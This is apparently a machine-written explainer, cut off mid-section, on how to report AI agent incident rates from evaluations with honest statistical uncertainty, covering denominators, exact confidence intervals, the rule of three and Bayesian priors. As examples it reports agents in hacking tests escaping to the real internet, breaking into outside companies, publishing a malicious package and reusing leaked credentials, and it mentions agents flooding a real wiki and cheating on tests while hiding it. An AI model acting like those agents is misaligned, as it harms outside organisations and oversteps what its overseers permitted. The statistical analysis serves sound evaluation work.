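# Reporting incident rates from large AI agent evaluations with honest uncertainty

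## What is an incident rate, and what is being counted?

An incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of occasions on which one could have been counted. Aviation authorities publish accidents per million flights, and hospitals publish infections per thousand patient-days. In 2026, AI developers disclosed figures that let readers calculate similar rates for AI agents. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task by itself over many steps. It runs a command, reads the output and uses it to choose the next command.

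Developers test their agents before release. An episode, also called a "run" or "rollout", is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and a transcript is the stored log of the agent's work. An evaluation campaign is a large set of test episodes across many tasks and often several models. Many campaigns measure hacking skill, usually through capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of secret text (the "flag") on a practice machine and the agent has to break in to read it. The agent chooses its own method. The practice network normally has no internet connection, so the agent can attack anything it finds there without hurting anyone.

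### Anthropic's 2026 disclosures

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the transcripts of its hacking tests for cases where an agent had reached the internet. It did so because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents among 141,006 episodes in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In each incident, Claude broke into a different outside organisation. All three began in practice environments from one outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told the agent that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that it did.

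The July count was three incidents in six episodes. The first incident spanned four episodes of the same exercise, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared a name with a real company. The model made no progress on the practice machine, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second incident, a single episode, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials, which the model used to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third, also a single episode, an internal research model lost its practice target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's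 application, then stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

On September 9, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, found in a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own practice target unreachable. It tried to give up the task, could not because of a fault in the test software, and ended up with administrator access to a third party's machine. That makes four incidents in seven episodes, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

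### One set of events, several fractions

A reader who wants "the" incident rate from these disclosures can compute at least three.

| Count | Divided by | Fraction | Per million | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 episodes | 1 in 47,002 | 21 | How many separate break-ins did the campaign produce for its size? |
| 6 affected episodes | 141,006 episodes | 1 in 23,501 | 43 | How likely is it that an episode drawn at random from the campaign contains a break-in? |
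| 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts | about 1 in 120 million | 0.008 | How rare are the known break-ins in the company's stored logs? |

The second and third fractions differ by a factor of more than 5,000, though both are calculated correctly. Someone deciding whether to start one more episode of the same kind needs the fraction that counts affected episodes. Someone estimating how many outside organisations a campaign of this size may harm will do better with the one that counts incidents, because four attacks on one company still leave only one company to notify and compensate.

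The September total of seven affected episodes should not be divided by the July denominator of 141,006, because the seventh episode came from outside that set. Anthropic did not give the size of the set that contained it, so we can only put an upper bound on the combined fraction of known cases. Seven over 141,006 is 1 in 20,144, and the combined fraction must be lower because counting the missing episodes would enlarge the denominator.

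The fraction of 1 in 120 million needs more care because its denominator mixes different kinds of transcripts. Anthropic says the 481 million transcripts include everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that probes models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, logs from reinforcement learning, and sub-agent logs. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, so its logs come from a model that is still changing, often while it works on tasks that give it no reason to attack anything. Sub-agents are helper copies that an agent starts for part of a job, and each has its own log, so one episode can be counted many times in the total. The numerator also counts incidents rather than transcripts. The four incidents comprise seven episodes, and dividing seven by 481 million gives about 1 in 69 million.

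The fraction depends on the mix of logs in the archive. If the archive had been twice as large, and all the additional logs had come from harmless training exercises, the fraction would have halved to 1 in 240 million even though no model had behaved differently. If the search was good, the fraction gives some indication of how widely break-ins of this kind had spread through the company's work, but it is not an estimate of the risk in a hacking test. Press coverage still invited that reading. The headline of Stan (2026), *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, implies that the scan found the four cases, but Anthropic knew of all four before the scan began.

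Smaller differences in wording can also change a denominator. The July post counts evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes the same set simply as cybersecurity evaluation runs. By September, Anthropic was referring to "transcripts", which is misleading unless every run left exactly one transcript.

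Some published counts have no denominator. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. How reassuring this is depends on the number of episodes scanned, which the statement does not include. Zero break-ins in 500,000 episodes would be much stronger evidence of a low rate than zero in 500.

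### Choices to fix before counting

Whether there were three incidents or six depends on the unit, and other units would give other counts. Anthropic grouped its six episodes by the organisation attacked. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, used the same grouping and gave the July disclosure three entries. Grouping by cause would give a smaller number, perhaps one, since all the break-ins began with internet access that somebody had left open in one partner's environments. Counting actions, meaning single commands or tool calls, would give a far larger number. The Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely contains 2,074 actions. The model found the real company at about action 1,816 and had lost access by about action 1,969, so the attack in that one episode took roughly 150 actions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after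 agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly dormant German wiki to which OpenAI's agents had been writing, and the company refers to the whole affair in the singular, as "the wiki incident".

The right unit depends on the question. Incidents suit questions about victims and causes, episodes suit questions about the risk of running an agent once more, and actions may suit an engineer setting up a monitor that checks every command. Readers will misunderstand a rate if its numerator counts one unit and they assume another.

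A count also needs a severity threshold. Anthropic's July definition counts an event only if the model reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from August 31, reports that models in the company's internal evaluations had used various misconfigurations in their sandboxes (the sealed-off computers on which tests run), though never in a way that compromised an outside system. The July definition excludes these events, but a broader one, such as "the agent used a path that should have been closed", would include them all and raise the rate by an amount that nobody outside the company can calculate.

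Other organisations use different criteria. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that separates incidents from hazards. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) includes a machine-written explanation that the label "incident" applies because the harm had actually occurred and the AI system played a pivotal part in it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* instead covers cases in which the agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. It grades each case in four tiers for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and four for deception. An agent that cheats on a programming test and hides it could enter METR's catalogue without having harmed anyone. An agent that broke into a real company while sincerely believing its instructions allowed it would clearly meet Anthropic's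 criteria, but might not meet METR's.

Legal categories add another threshold because they affect which events a company must report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to people's health, rights or property, or to the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had treated the wiki posts as closer to a research finding than a breach, so a tally that included only breaches would omit all 17,000 posts.

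An incident rate also depends on whether failed attempts count. The research model in the July disclosure scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one. In September, Anthropic first wrote that the model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, then corrected this a day later to say that it had tried several and entered one. The correction does not change the number of incidents, but it would change a count of compromised systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted attempts in its own case that summer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gives 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, and the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes describes the attempts as unsuccessful. Under Anthropic's July definition, AISI's count would apparently be zero. Attempts are worth reporting separately because success depends on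 the target's defences as well as on the agent. They are harder to define, though, because someone has to decide when looking around becomes trying to get in.

The last choice is how to measure exposure in the denominator. A 34-hour episode gives an agent more chances to cause an incident than a ten-minute episode, but a count per episode treats them alike. In a hypothetical example, campaign A has 10,000 one-hour episodes, campaign B has 1,000 twenty-hour episodes, and each produces two incidents. B's incident rate is ten times A's per episode (1 in 500 against 1 in 5,000) but half of A's per hour (1 in 10,000 against 1 in 5,000).

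A rate per hour also has a weakness, because it assumes that one hour is about as risky as another, and the Anthropic transcripts give little support for that. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its legitimate target before it turned to the real company. The research model looked elsewhere only after its practice machine, set to run for 24 hours, had shut down. Mythos 5, however, was on the real internet by about action 30 of 1,881. In at least two of these cases the risk arose late, after something had failed, so twenty one-hour episodes would not have been as risky as one twenty-hour episode. A rate per episode is still usable if readers know how long the episodes were and do not apply it to much shorter or longer ones.

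### The true rate and the observed fraction

Suppose that, after making all these choices, we count three incidents in 141,006 episodes. If the search found every incident, this fraction is exact for those episodes. Uncertainty arises when we use it as evidence about what would happen next time.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an agent that attempts the same task twice may take two different paths. Every episode therefore has some probability of ending in an incident. The true rate is the average of these probabilities over the campaign, or equivalently the fraction of episodes that would end in an incident if the developer could repeat the whole campaign endlessly under the same conditions. Nobody can observe this rate, but the fraction observed in a single run of the campaign, 1 in 47,002, is an estimate of it.

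The "same conditions" are a particular mix of models and tasks, including the misconfigured environments, so the true rate describes that mix rather than Claude in general. The rate would change if Anthropic closed the open connection or ran more episodes of the exercise with the unlucky company name.

How far an observed count may stray from the true rate is a question for probability theory, and two standard models answer it. The binomial distribution describes the number of affected episodes when each of n episodes is affected with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly k affected episodes is

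P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

The part p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) is the chance that k particular episodes go wrong and the rest do not. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k episodes out of n.

When n is large and p is tiny, a simpler formula gives almost the same values. This is the Poisson distribution, which needs only the expected number of incidents, λ = n × p:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

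Here e is the constant 2.718… and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). With 141,006 episodes and a rate near 1 in 47,002, the two formulas agree to at least four decimal places. They differ mostly in meaning, because a binomial count includes each episode at most once, while a Poisson count records events over an amount of exposure. The binomial therefore suits "affected episodes", and the Poisson also suits incidents per hour or episodes that might contain several events.

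If the true rate were exactly 1 in 47,002, λ would be 3. The Poisson formula would then give exactly three incidents in only 22% of repeated campaigns, none in 5%, and six or more in about 8%. So if two developers tested equally dangerous agents equally hard, one could report no incidents and the other six purely by chance.

Both models assume that incidents are independent, meaning that one incident makes another neither more nor less likely. The six affected episodes are not independent, because four of them were attempts at the same exercise, with the same misleading name and the same open connection. The three incidents come closer to independence, but they also share a partner and a kind of mistake. A Poisson variable has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) equal to its mean. When incidents cluster, the real variance is larger, so any calculation that treats the six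 episodes as independent will overstate the precision of its result.

### What a confidence interval claims

The Poisson formula gives the likely counts for a known true rate. In practice, evaluators know the count but not the true rate, so they use a confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising.

A common way to build a 95% interval from the three incidents is to keep every true rate at which a count of three or fewer and a count of three or more would each have at least a 2.5% chance. At a rate of about 1 in 14,100 episodes, we would expect ten incidents and see three or fewer only 1% of the time, so that rate is hard to believe and falls outside the interval. A rate of about 1 in 705,000 also falls outside and is even harder to believe, because we would expect 0.2 incidents and see three or more in only about one in 900 campaigns.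 The rates at which we would expect one or six incidents are more believable and stay in the interval. With one expected, we would see three or more 8% of the time, and with six expected, we would see three or fewer 15% of the time.

The 95% describes the method. If many developers ran many campaigns and each computed an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain their campaign's true rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the one interval printed in a given report. Calculating that probability also requires a judgement of how plausible the various rates were before the data came in. People constantly confuse the two readings, often with little harm, but when counts are very small, the prior judgement can change the answer considerably.

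A confidence interval accounts only for random variation among independent episodes. If the search missed incidents, or if the denominator includes logs that do not belong there, the interval will be around the wrong rate. For example, computing a confidence interval for four in 481 million would not make 481 million a more suitable denominator.

### Definitions chosen after the data

The guarantee also fails if someone chose the definition of an incident after seeing what happened. This is easy to overlook because the calculation is the same either way.

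Suppose that a developer could count any of twenty unrelated kinds of misbehaviour, each with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 episodes, and that the campaign has 100,000 episodes. Each kind occurs once on average, but by the Poisson formula there is about an 81% chance that at least one kind occurs three or more times. In that case, a critic who reports the most frequent kind will publish at least triple its true rate. It is also almost certain that at least one kind does not occur at all, so a developer who wants a clean record can report that one. Both could compute their intervals correctly, but the reported rates would still be biased because each chose which kind to report after seeing the results.

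In real cases, the definition of an incident usually shifts a little towards the events that prompted it. Anthropic's July review partly avoided this problem because the idea of what to look for came from OpenAI's disclosure, not from Anthropic's own transcripts. The September search is more exposed because its threshold, "similar or worse severity", is based on the four incidents already known. Those four count by construction, while an event slightly milder than the mildest of them would not. METR's catalogue includes 18 cases from its own evaluations, which staff chose as the most interesting in a quick review, out of more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. METR discloses this, and it is a reasonable way to collect examples, but dividing the 18 by any number of episodes would give a figure that depends as much on what interested METR as on how the agents behaved.

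Defining an incident before anyone reads the transcripts avoids the problem. If known incidents prompted the definition, evaluators can still use them to draft it, then count incidents only in episodes they didn't use for drafting.

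## How uncertain is a rate based on a few incidents, or on none?

Three incidents in 141,006 episodes give an observed rate of 1 in 47,002, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 (an exact 95% confidence interval). The upper end of that range is about 14 times the lower end. If a campaign has no incidents, the range runs from zero to an upper limit that depends on the number of episodes.

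The calculations below assume that episodes are independent and equally risky, and that the search found every incident. Unequal risk has little effect if every episode's risk is small and the conclusion is about the same mix of tasks. It matters more when someone applies the rate to new tasks. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites coding tests in which the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

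### Why the usual error bar fails

The familiar way to show uncertainty is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors (1.96, to be exact). The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For k affected episodes out of n, with p̂ = k/n, it is

SE = √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n).

The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the method for language-model tests at a time when most question-and-answer tests were published without error bars. Miller also advised developers to report the number of questions and the standard error with every score. This practice has spread slowly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark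 papers reported any statistics, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar criticism of agent benchmarks.

Miller's formula suits a test with thousands of questions and a score of, say, 70%, but not a count of a few incidents or none. With three incidents in 141,006 episodes, the standard error is about √3, or 1.73 incidents, and the interval runs from −0.39 to 6.39 incidents, although a count can't be negative. With no incidents, p̂ is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though a campaign without incidents doesn't prove that the risk is zero.

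Cutting off the negative part would not fix the method, because its intervals also contain the true rate less often than they should. Statisticians call the share of intervals that contain the true value "coverage", but that word has another meaning in incident searches, so "capture rate" is clearer here. If the true rate implies an average of three incidents per campaign, the usual 95% interval has a capture rate of only 80%. About one campaign in five will produce one incident or none, and even the interval around one incident stops at 2.96, just below the true average of three. If the true average is one, the capture rate drops to 63%, mostly because 37% of campaigns produce no incidents.

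Running more episodes does not reliably raise the capture rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated capture rates for an event with a true probability of 1 in 200. The capture rate rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The extra trial moves the upper end of the interval around a single event from just above 1 in 200 to just below it, so the interval now misses the true probability in every study that finds exactly one event, about 15% of the total. Textbooks often permit the method if np(1 − p), roughly the expected number of events, is at least 5. Brown and colleagues showed that the capture rate can still fall to 87.5% or lower under that rule, however large the sample.

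A large number of episodes therefore doesn't make the method reliable when incidents are few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) is the best-known criticism of the method in AI testing. Its full title warns against the method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but the paper accepts it for benchmarks with thousands. In 80,000 simulated sets of test results with between 3 and 100 questions each, the nominal 95% intervals captured the true score only 92.5% of the time even at 100 questions. These results don't show that the method is safe for 141,006 episodes with an incident rate near 1 in 47,000. The main simulations drew the true score evenly between 0 and 1, so almost none of the simulated models had a success rate that low. Bowyer et al. also say that there is no fixed number of questions above which the method becomes sound.

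The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. It draws many new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their results as the interval. If the data contain no incidents, neither does any new sample, so the interval is again zero to zero. With three incidents, the interval runs from 0 to 7, which still leaves out some high rates that are consistent with the data. Arawjo warns against using the bootstrap for small evaluations.

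### Exact intervals

The 95% interval built earlier from the three incidents avoids the bell curve, because it works directly with the Poisson formula. The statistician Garwood published the method in 1936, and its two ends can be calculated exactly. Call the expected number of incidents λ. After three incidents, the lower end is the λ at which three or more would occur with probability 2.5%:

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ = 0.62.

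The upper end is the λ at which three or fewer would occur with probability 2.5%:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, so λ = 8.77.

Dividing both by 141,006 gives 4.4 and 62 incidents per million episodes, or 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000.

This construction guarantees that the interval misses the true λ in at most 5% of campaigns, whatever the value of λ. The true λ lies above the interval only if the campaign produced one of the unusually low counts that together have at most a 2.5% chance, and the same limit applies to the unusually high counts that would put λ below the interval.

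Nobody has to solve these equations by trial and error. Suppose that incidents arrive at random as the campaign proceeds. At most three have occurred by the end exactly when the fourth has yet to arrive, so a question about counts is also a question about waiting times. If the units are such that one incident arrives per unit on average, twice the waiting time for the fourth incident follows a standard distribution, the chi-squared with 8 degrees of freedom. For k incidents this gives

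lower end = ½ × χ²(0.025; 2k) and upper end = ½ × χ²(0.975; 2k + 2),

where χ²(q; d) is the value below which a share q of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom lies. Any spreadsheet has this function. For k = 0 the lower end is simply zero.

Clopper and Pearson had applied the same idea to the binomial distribution in 1934. Their lower end is the probability p at which k or more affected episodes out of n would occur 2.5% of the time, and their upper end is the p at which k or fewer would. For three in 141,006, the two methods agree to at least three significant figures. They differ more when the event is common or the sample is small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through a figure from the model card of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.33%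 to 3.09%, and the Poisson upper end would be 3.12%. For a hypothetical 3 affected episodes in 20, the upper end would be 38% with the binomial method, which is correct here, and 44% with the Poisson.

Because counts are whole numbers, the Clopper-Pearson interval cannot capture the true rate exactly 95% of the time, so it guarantees at least 95% by being wider than necessary. When the expected number of incidents is three, it captures the true rate 98.8% of the time. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" and recommend other intervals, two of which, the Wilson and the Jeffreys, are now common in AI evaluation. The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate instead of using the observed rate, so it does not shrink to zero width when there are no incidents. The Jeffreys interval comes from a Bayesian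 calculation with a particular vague prior.

The table gives all four 95% intervals as expected numbers of incidents, for a campaign in which incidents are rare. Dividing their endpoints by the number of episodes gives intervals for the rate.

| Incidents observed | Usual error bar | Exact (Garwood) | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 3.84 | 0 to 2.51 |
| 1 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.18 to 5.66 | 0.11 to 4.67 |
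| 3 | −0.39 to 6.39 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 1.02 to 8.82 | 0.84 to 8.01 |
| 10 | 3.80 to 16.20 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 5.43 to 18.41 | 5.14 to 17.74 |
| 100 | 80.4 to 119.6 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 82.2 to 121.6 | 81.8 to 121.1 |

The choice of method hardly matters at 100 incidents but matters a good deal at one, especially at the lower end, where Wilson's figure is seven times the exact one. Brown and colleagues found that Wilson's capture rate falls to 83.8% when the expected number of events is about 0.18. At that rate, 16% of campaigns produce an incident, and all of them yield an interval entirely above the true rate. People also hear about these campaigns rather than the ones without incidents. Brown and colleagues therefore proposed a correction that replaces Wilson's lower end, for counts of up to two or three, with one calculated from the Poisson formula. Their correction to Jeffreys replaces its upper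 end at zero events with the Clopper-Pearson value. The corrected versions therefore use parts of the exact method at the very small counts that AI incidents have produced so far.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Wilson or Bayesian interval to the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which they too find needlessly wide. Their advice is sensible for accuracy scores, but the exact interval seems the better default for a handful of incidents. It is not much wider, and a developer can defend it without arguing about where the true rate is likely to be.

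### When nothing happened

A count of zero allows a much simpler calculation. If each episode has probability p of an incident, the chance that n episodes all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains believable at the 95% level is the one that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

The "rule of three" gets its name from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known among doctors in 1983 with an article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. With fewer patients, it overstates the limit somewhat. For 10 patients, the rule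 gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. Doctors needed the reminder for the same reason AI developers do. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), clinical studies without any adverse events commonly left out the interval because the usual approximate methods do not work at zero.

The table above gives an upper limit of 3.69 for zero incidents, while the rule of three gives 3. The table uses two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With zero incidents, the lower limit is zero and the true rate can't be below it, so the rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side. Either convention is acceptable if the developer states which one it used.

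Zero break-ins in 500 episodes would put the true rate below about 1 in 167, and zero in 500,000 would put it below about 1 in 167,000. Anthropic's campaign had break-ins at three organisations in 141,006 episodes, or about 1 in 47,000. If another developer ran the same number of episodes with no break-ins, the upper limit on its true rate would also be about 1 in 47,000, because the rule divides 3 by the number of episodes. That developer could therefore only just claim, at the 95% level, that its true rate was below the rate Anthropic observed.

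Kaur applies the same reasoning to published safety tests. A perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content, can show only that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. It barely helps distinguish between rates far below that limit. A model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time if its true rate were 1 in 1,000, and 77% of the time if it were 1 in 2,000. Someone who had considered those two rates equally likely should barely change their mind after seeing a perfect score. The rule can also be used to plan an evaluation. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes without an incident. Making a rate of 1 in 200,000 ten times more credible, relative to 1 in 100,000, than it was before the test takes about 460,000.

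Zero incidents is also the expected result whenever the true rate is far below one in n. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary sampling of a sufficiently improbable output will almost certainly give an estimate of zero, yet the output may still occur in public use because that use is so extensive. A sample with no failures therefore can't be used to distinguish an extremely rare failure from an impossible one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the main limitations of Clopper-Pearson intervals for harmful outputs, because when the true probability is small, it takes an exceedingly large sample to raise the lower bound above zero.

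OpenAI published the largest count of this kind in March 2026, from a system that monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of transcripts. No real conversation had triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming (an AI secretly and consistently pursuing its own aims).

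"Tens of millions" could mean 20 million or 90 million. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of top-level alerts of 1 in 6.7 million if it means 20 million, and 1 in 30 million if it means 90 million. The more cautious choice is 1 in 6.7 million. The rate of scheming could be higher than the rate of alerts, since the monitor may have missed cases, and many routine coding jobs may have offered no occasion for scheming.

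The same disclosure mentions about 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts. Chance adds little uncertainty to that count, since the exact interval is 939 to 1,064, or about 6% either way. The denominator is far less certain, and the rate would be 1 in 20,000 if there were 20 million trajectories but 1 in 90,000 if there were 90 million. Many of the alerts also came from OpenAI staff who were deliberately provoking the agents to test the system, and the report does not give the number of such alerts. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate a rate of genuine misbehaviour from the 1,000, and adding a confidence interval would hide this problem.

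### Adding what was known before

Confidence intervals use only the count, but evaluators usually know something about the rate before a campaign starts, for example from earlier models or similar tests. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The evaluator first writes down a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the data are collected. The evaluator then multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed count at each rate and rescales the result so that it totals 1. This gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is given the data.

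Two families of priors make this easy. For a binomial count the natural choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Seeing k affected episodes in n multiplies this by p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), so the posterior is again a Beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

For a Poisson count with rate r per episode, the Gamma distribution, proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br), plays the same part:

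Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + k, b + n), with mean (a + k) / (b + n).

The second rule has a convenient interpretation. The prior counts as if the evaluator had already seen a incidents in b episodes.

The next table shows how the choice of prior affects the estimated incident rate for a campaign of 141,006 episodes. The two vague priors are standard choices. The other two are invented for illustration and represent earlier experience equivalent to one incident in 100,000 episodes and one in a million. For zero incidents, the table gives an upper bound that the true rate falls below with 95% probability. For three incidents, it gives the central 95% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability.

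| Prior | After 0 incidents, 95% upper limit | After 3 incidents, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all rates equally plausible) | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 129,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 167,000 to 1 in 18,000 |
| One incident in 100,000 episodes (invented) | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 221,000 to 1 in 27,000 |
| One incident in 1,000,000 episodes (invented) | 1 in 381,000 | 1 in 1,050,000 to 1 in 130,000 |

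A uniform prior gives the same upper limit as the rule of three when there are zero incidents, and the same upper limit as the exact interval when there are three. A reader who treats those two limits as 95% probabilities has in effect adopted a uniform prior, perhaps without knowing it.

That prior is less neutral than it looks, because it gives a rate above one half the same probability as a rate below. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed that vague priors statisticians regard as harmless can give very different results when no incidents have occurred. The uniform prior has a = 1 and the Jeffreys prior has a = 0.5. Lowering a from 1 to 0.1 would move the limit after a campaign with no incidents from 1 in 47,000 to 1 in 243,000, and as a approaches zero the limit does too. After three incidents, the same change would move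 the upper end of the interval only from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 19,000. The posterior depends on a + k, which falls tenfold when k is 0 but only from 4 to 3.1 when k is 3.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that a prior should use real knowledge. In their main example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, radiologists have given a new contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue visible in scans) to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times the 0.15% known for the old agent, but few doctors would have thought so high a risk plausible. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, that 95% limit fell to 0.11%.

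They also show that a bound that looks cautious can mislead when it is used in another calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a programme with about 13,000 correct negative results and no earlier positive. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the false-positive rate, which implied a chance of just under 2% that the child was ill. Using the mean of a posterior informed by medical experts instead gave about 5%. The high estimate of false positives made the illness look less likely, so it was not a cautious choice for a parent or doctor. The same problem arises when an incident rate is used to make a decision rather than to describe a campaign, and the decision will usually require the whole posterior instead of its upper limit.

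The main objection to informative priors is that somebody has to choose them. Bowyer and colleagues keep to uniform priors partly because prior knowledge, though it can make intervals narrower, is often unavailable or unreliable, and a badly chosen prior introduces bias. For safety claims, the developer that chooses the prior also has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from a low rate. In the table, the million-episode prior lowers the limit after a campaign with no incidents by a factor of eight, without any additional tests.

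Data can reveal a bad prior only if incidents occur. Under the million-episode prior, a campaign of 141,006 episodes had about 1 chance in 530 of producing three or more incidents. A developer who held that prior and then saw three incidents should doubt the prior rather than publish the resulting range, which excludes the observed rate of 1 in 47,002. The earlier million episodes might, for instance, have run on machines without an open internet connection. A developer who sees zero incidents gets no such warning, even though the prior has the most influence in that case.

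This is a reason to publish a rate with its exact interval first, followed by any Bayesian result and its prior. A reader who knows the number of incidents and the number of episodes can replace the developer's prior with a different one in one line of arithmetic. Developers rarely provide both numbers. In nine public documents from frontier AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

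## What if most episodes could never have produced an incident?

The exact interval for Anthropic's three incidents assumes that all 141,006 episodes were equally risky, but many of them may have carried no risk at all. An agent can break into an outside company only if it has an open route to the internet and looks beyond its assigned target. An episode without that route could not have harmed anyone outside the test, whatever the agent tried, and statisticians call its outcome a structural zero. An incident log records it as "no incident", the same as an episode that had the route and ended harmlessly. The second kind is a sampling zero, because another attempt might have gone differently.

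An episode is exposed if a network route is open, though the agent may or may not use it. The incident rate over all episodes depends on both the agent's behaviour and the state of the network. The rate among exposed episodes comes closer to describing the agent's behaviour alone.

### The missing number

Anthropic chose its 141,006 episodes because Claude "could have obtained internet access" in them, though in its September post the company says only that it "believed" this. Neither post gives the number of episodes in which Claude could actually have reached the internet, and no other public source does. That number may be far smaller than 141,006, since Anthropic says that most of its hacking tests run in environments without an internet connection. The online outlet BTW Media warned against using 141,006 as the denominator of any failure rate, because the runs differed in configuration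 and opportunity.

The first stage of the wider September search flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. This is not a count of the episodes that could have produced an incident, because a web address can appear in the log of a machine with no internet access, and an agent that had access may never have used it and so left no sign of it.

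We can still set limits on the rate among exposed episodes. All six affected episodes must have been exposed, so the July set contains between 6 and 141,006 exposed episodes. The observed rate among them is therefore at least 1 in 23,501 and could be as high as 100%.

### Two models for counts with too many zeros

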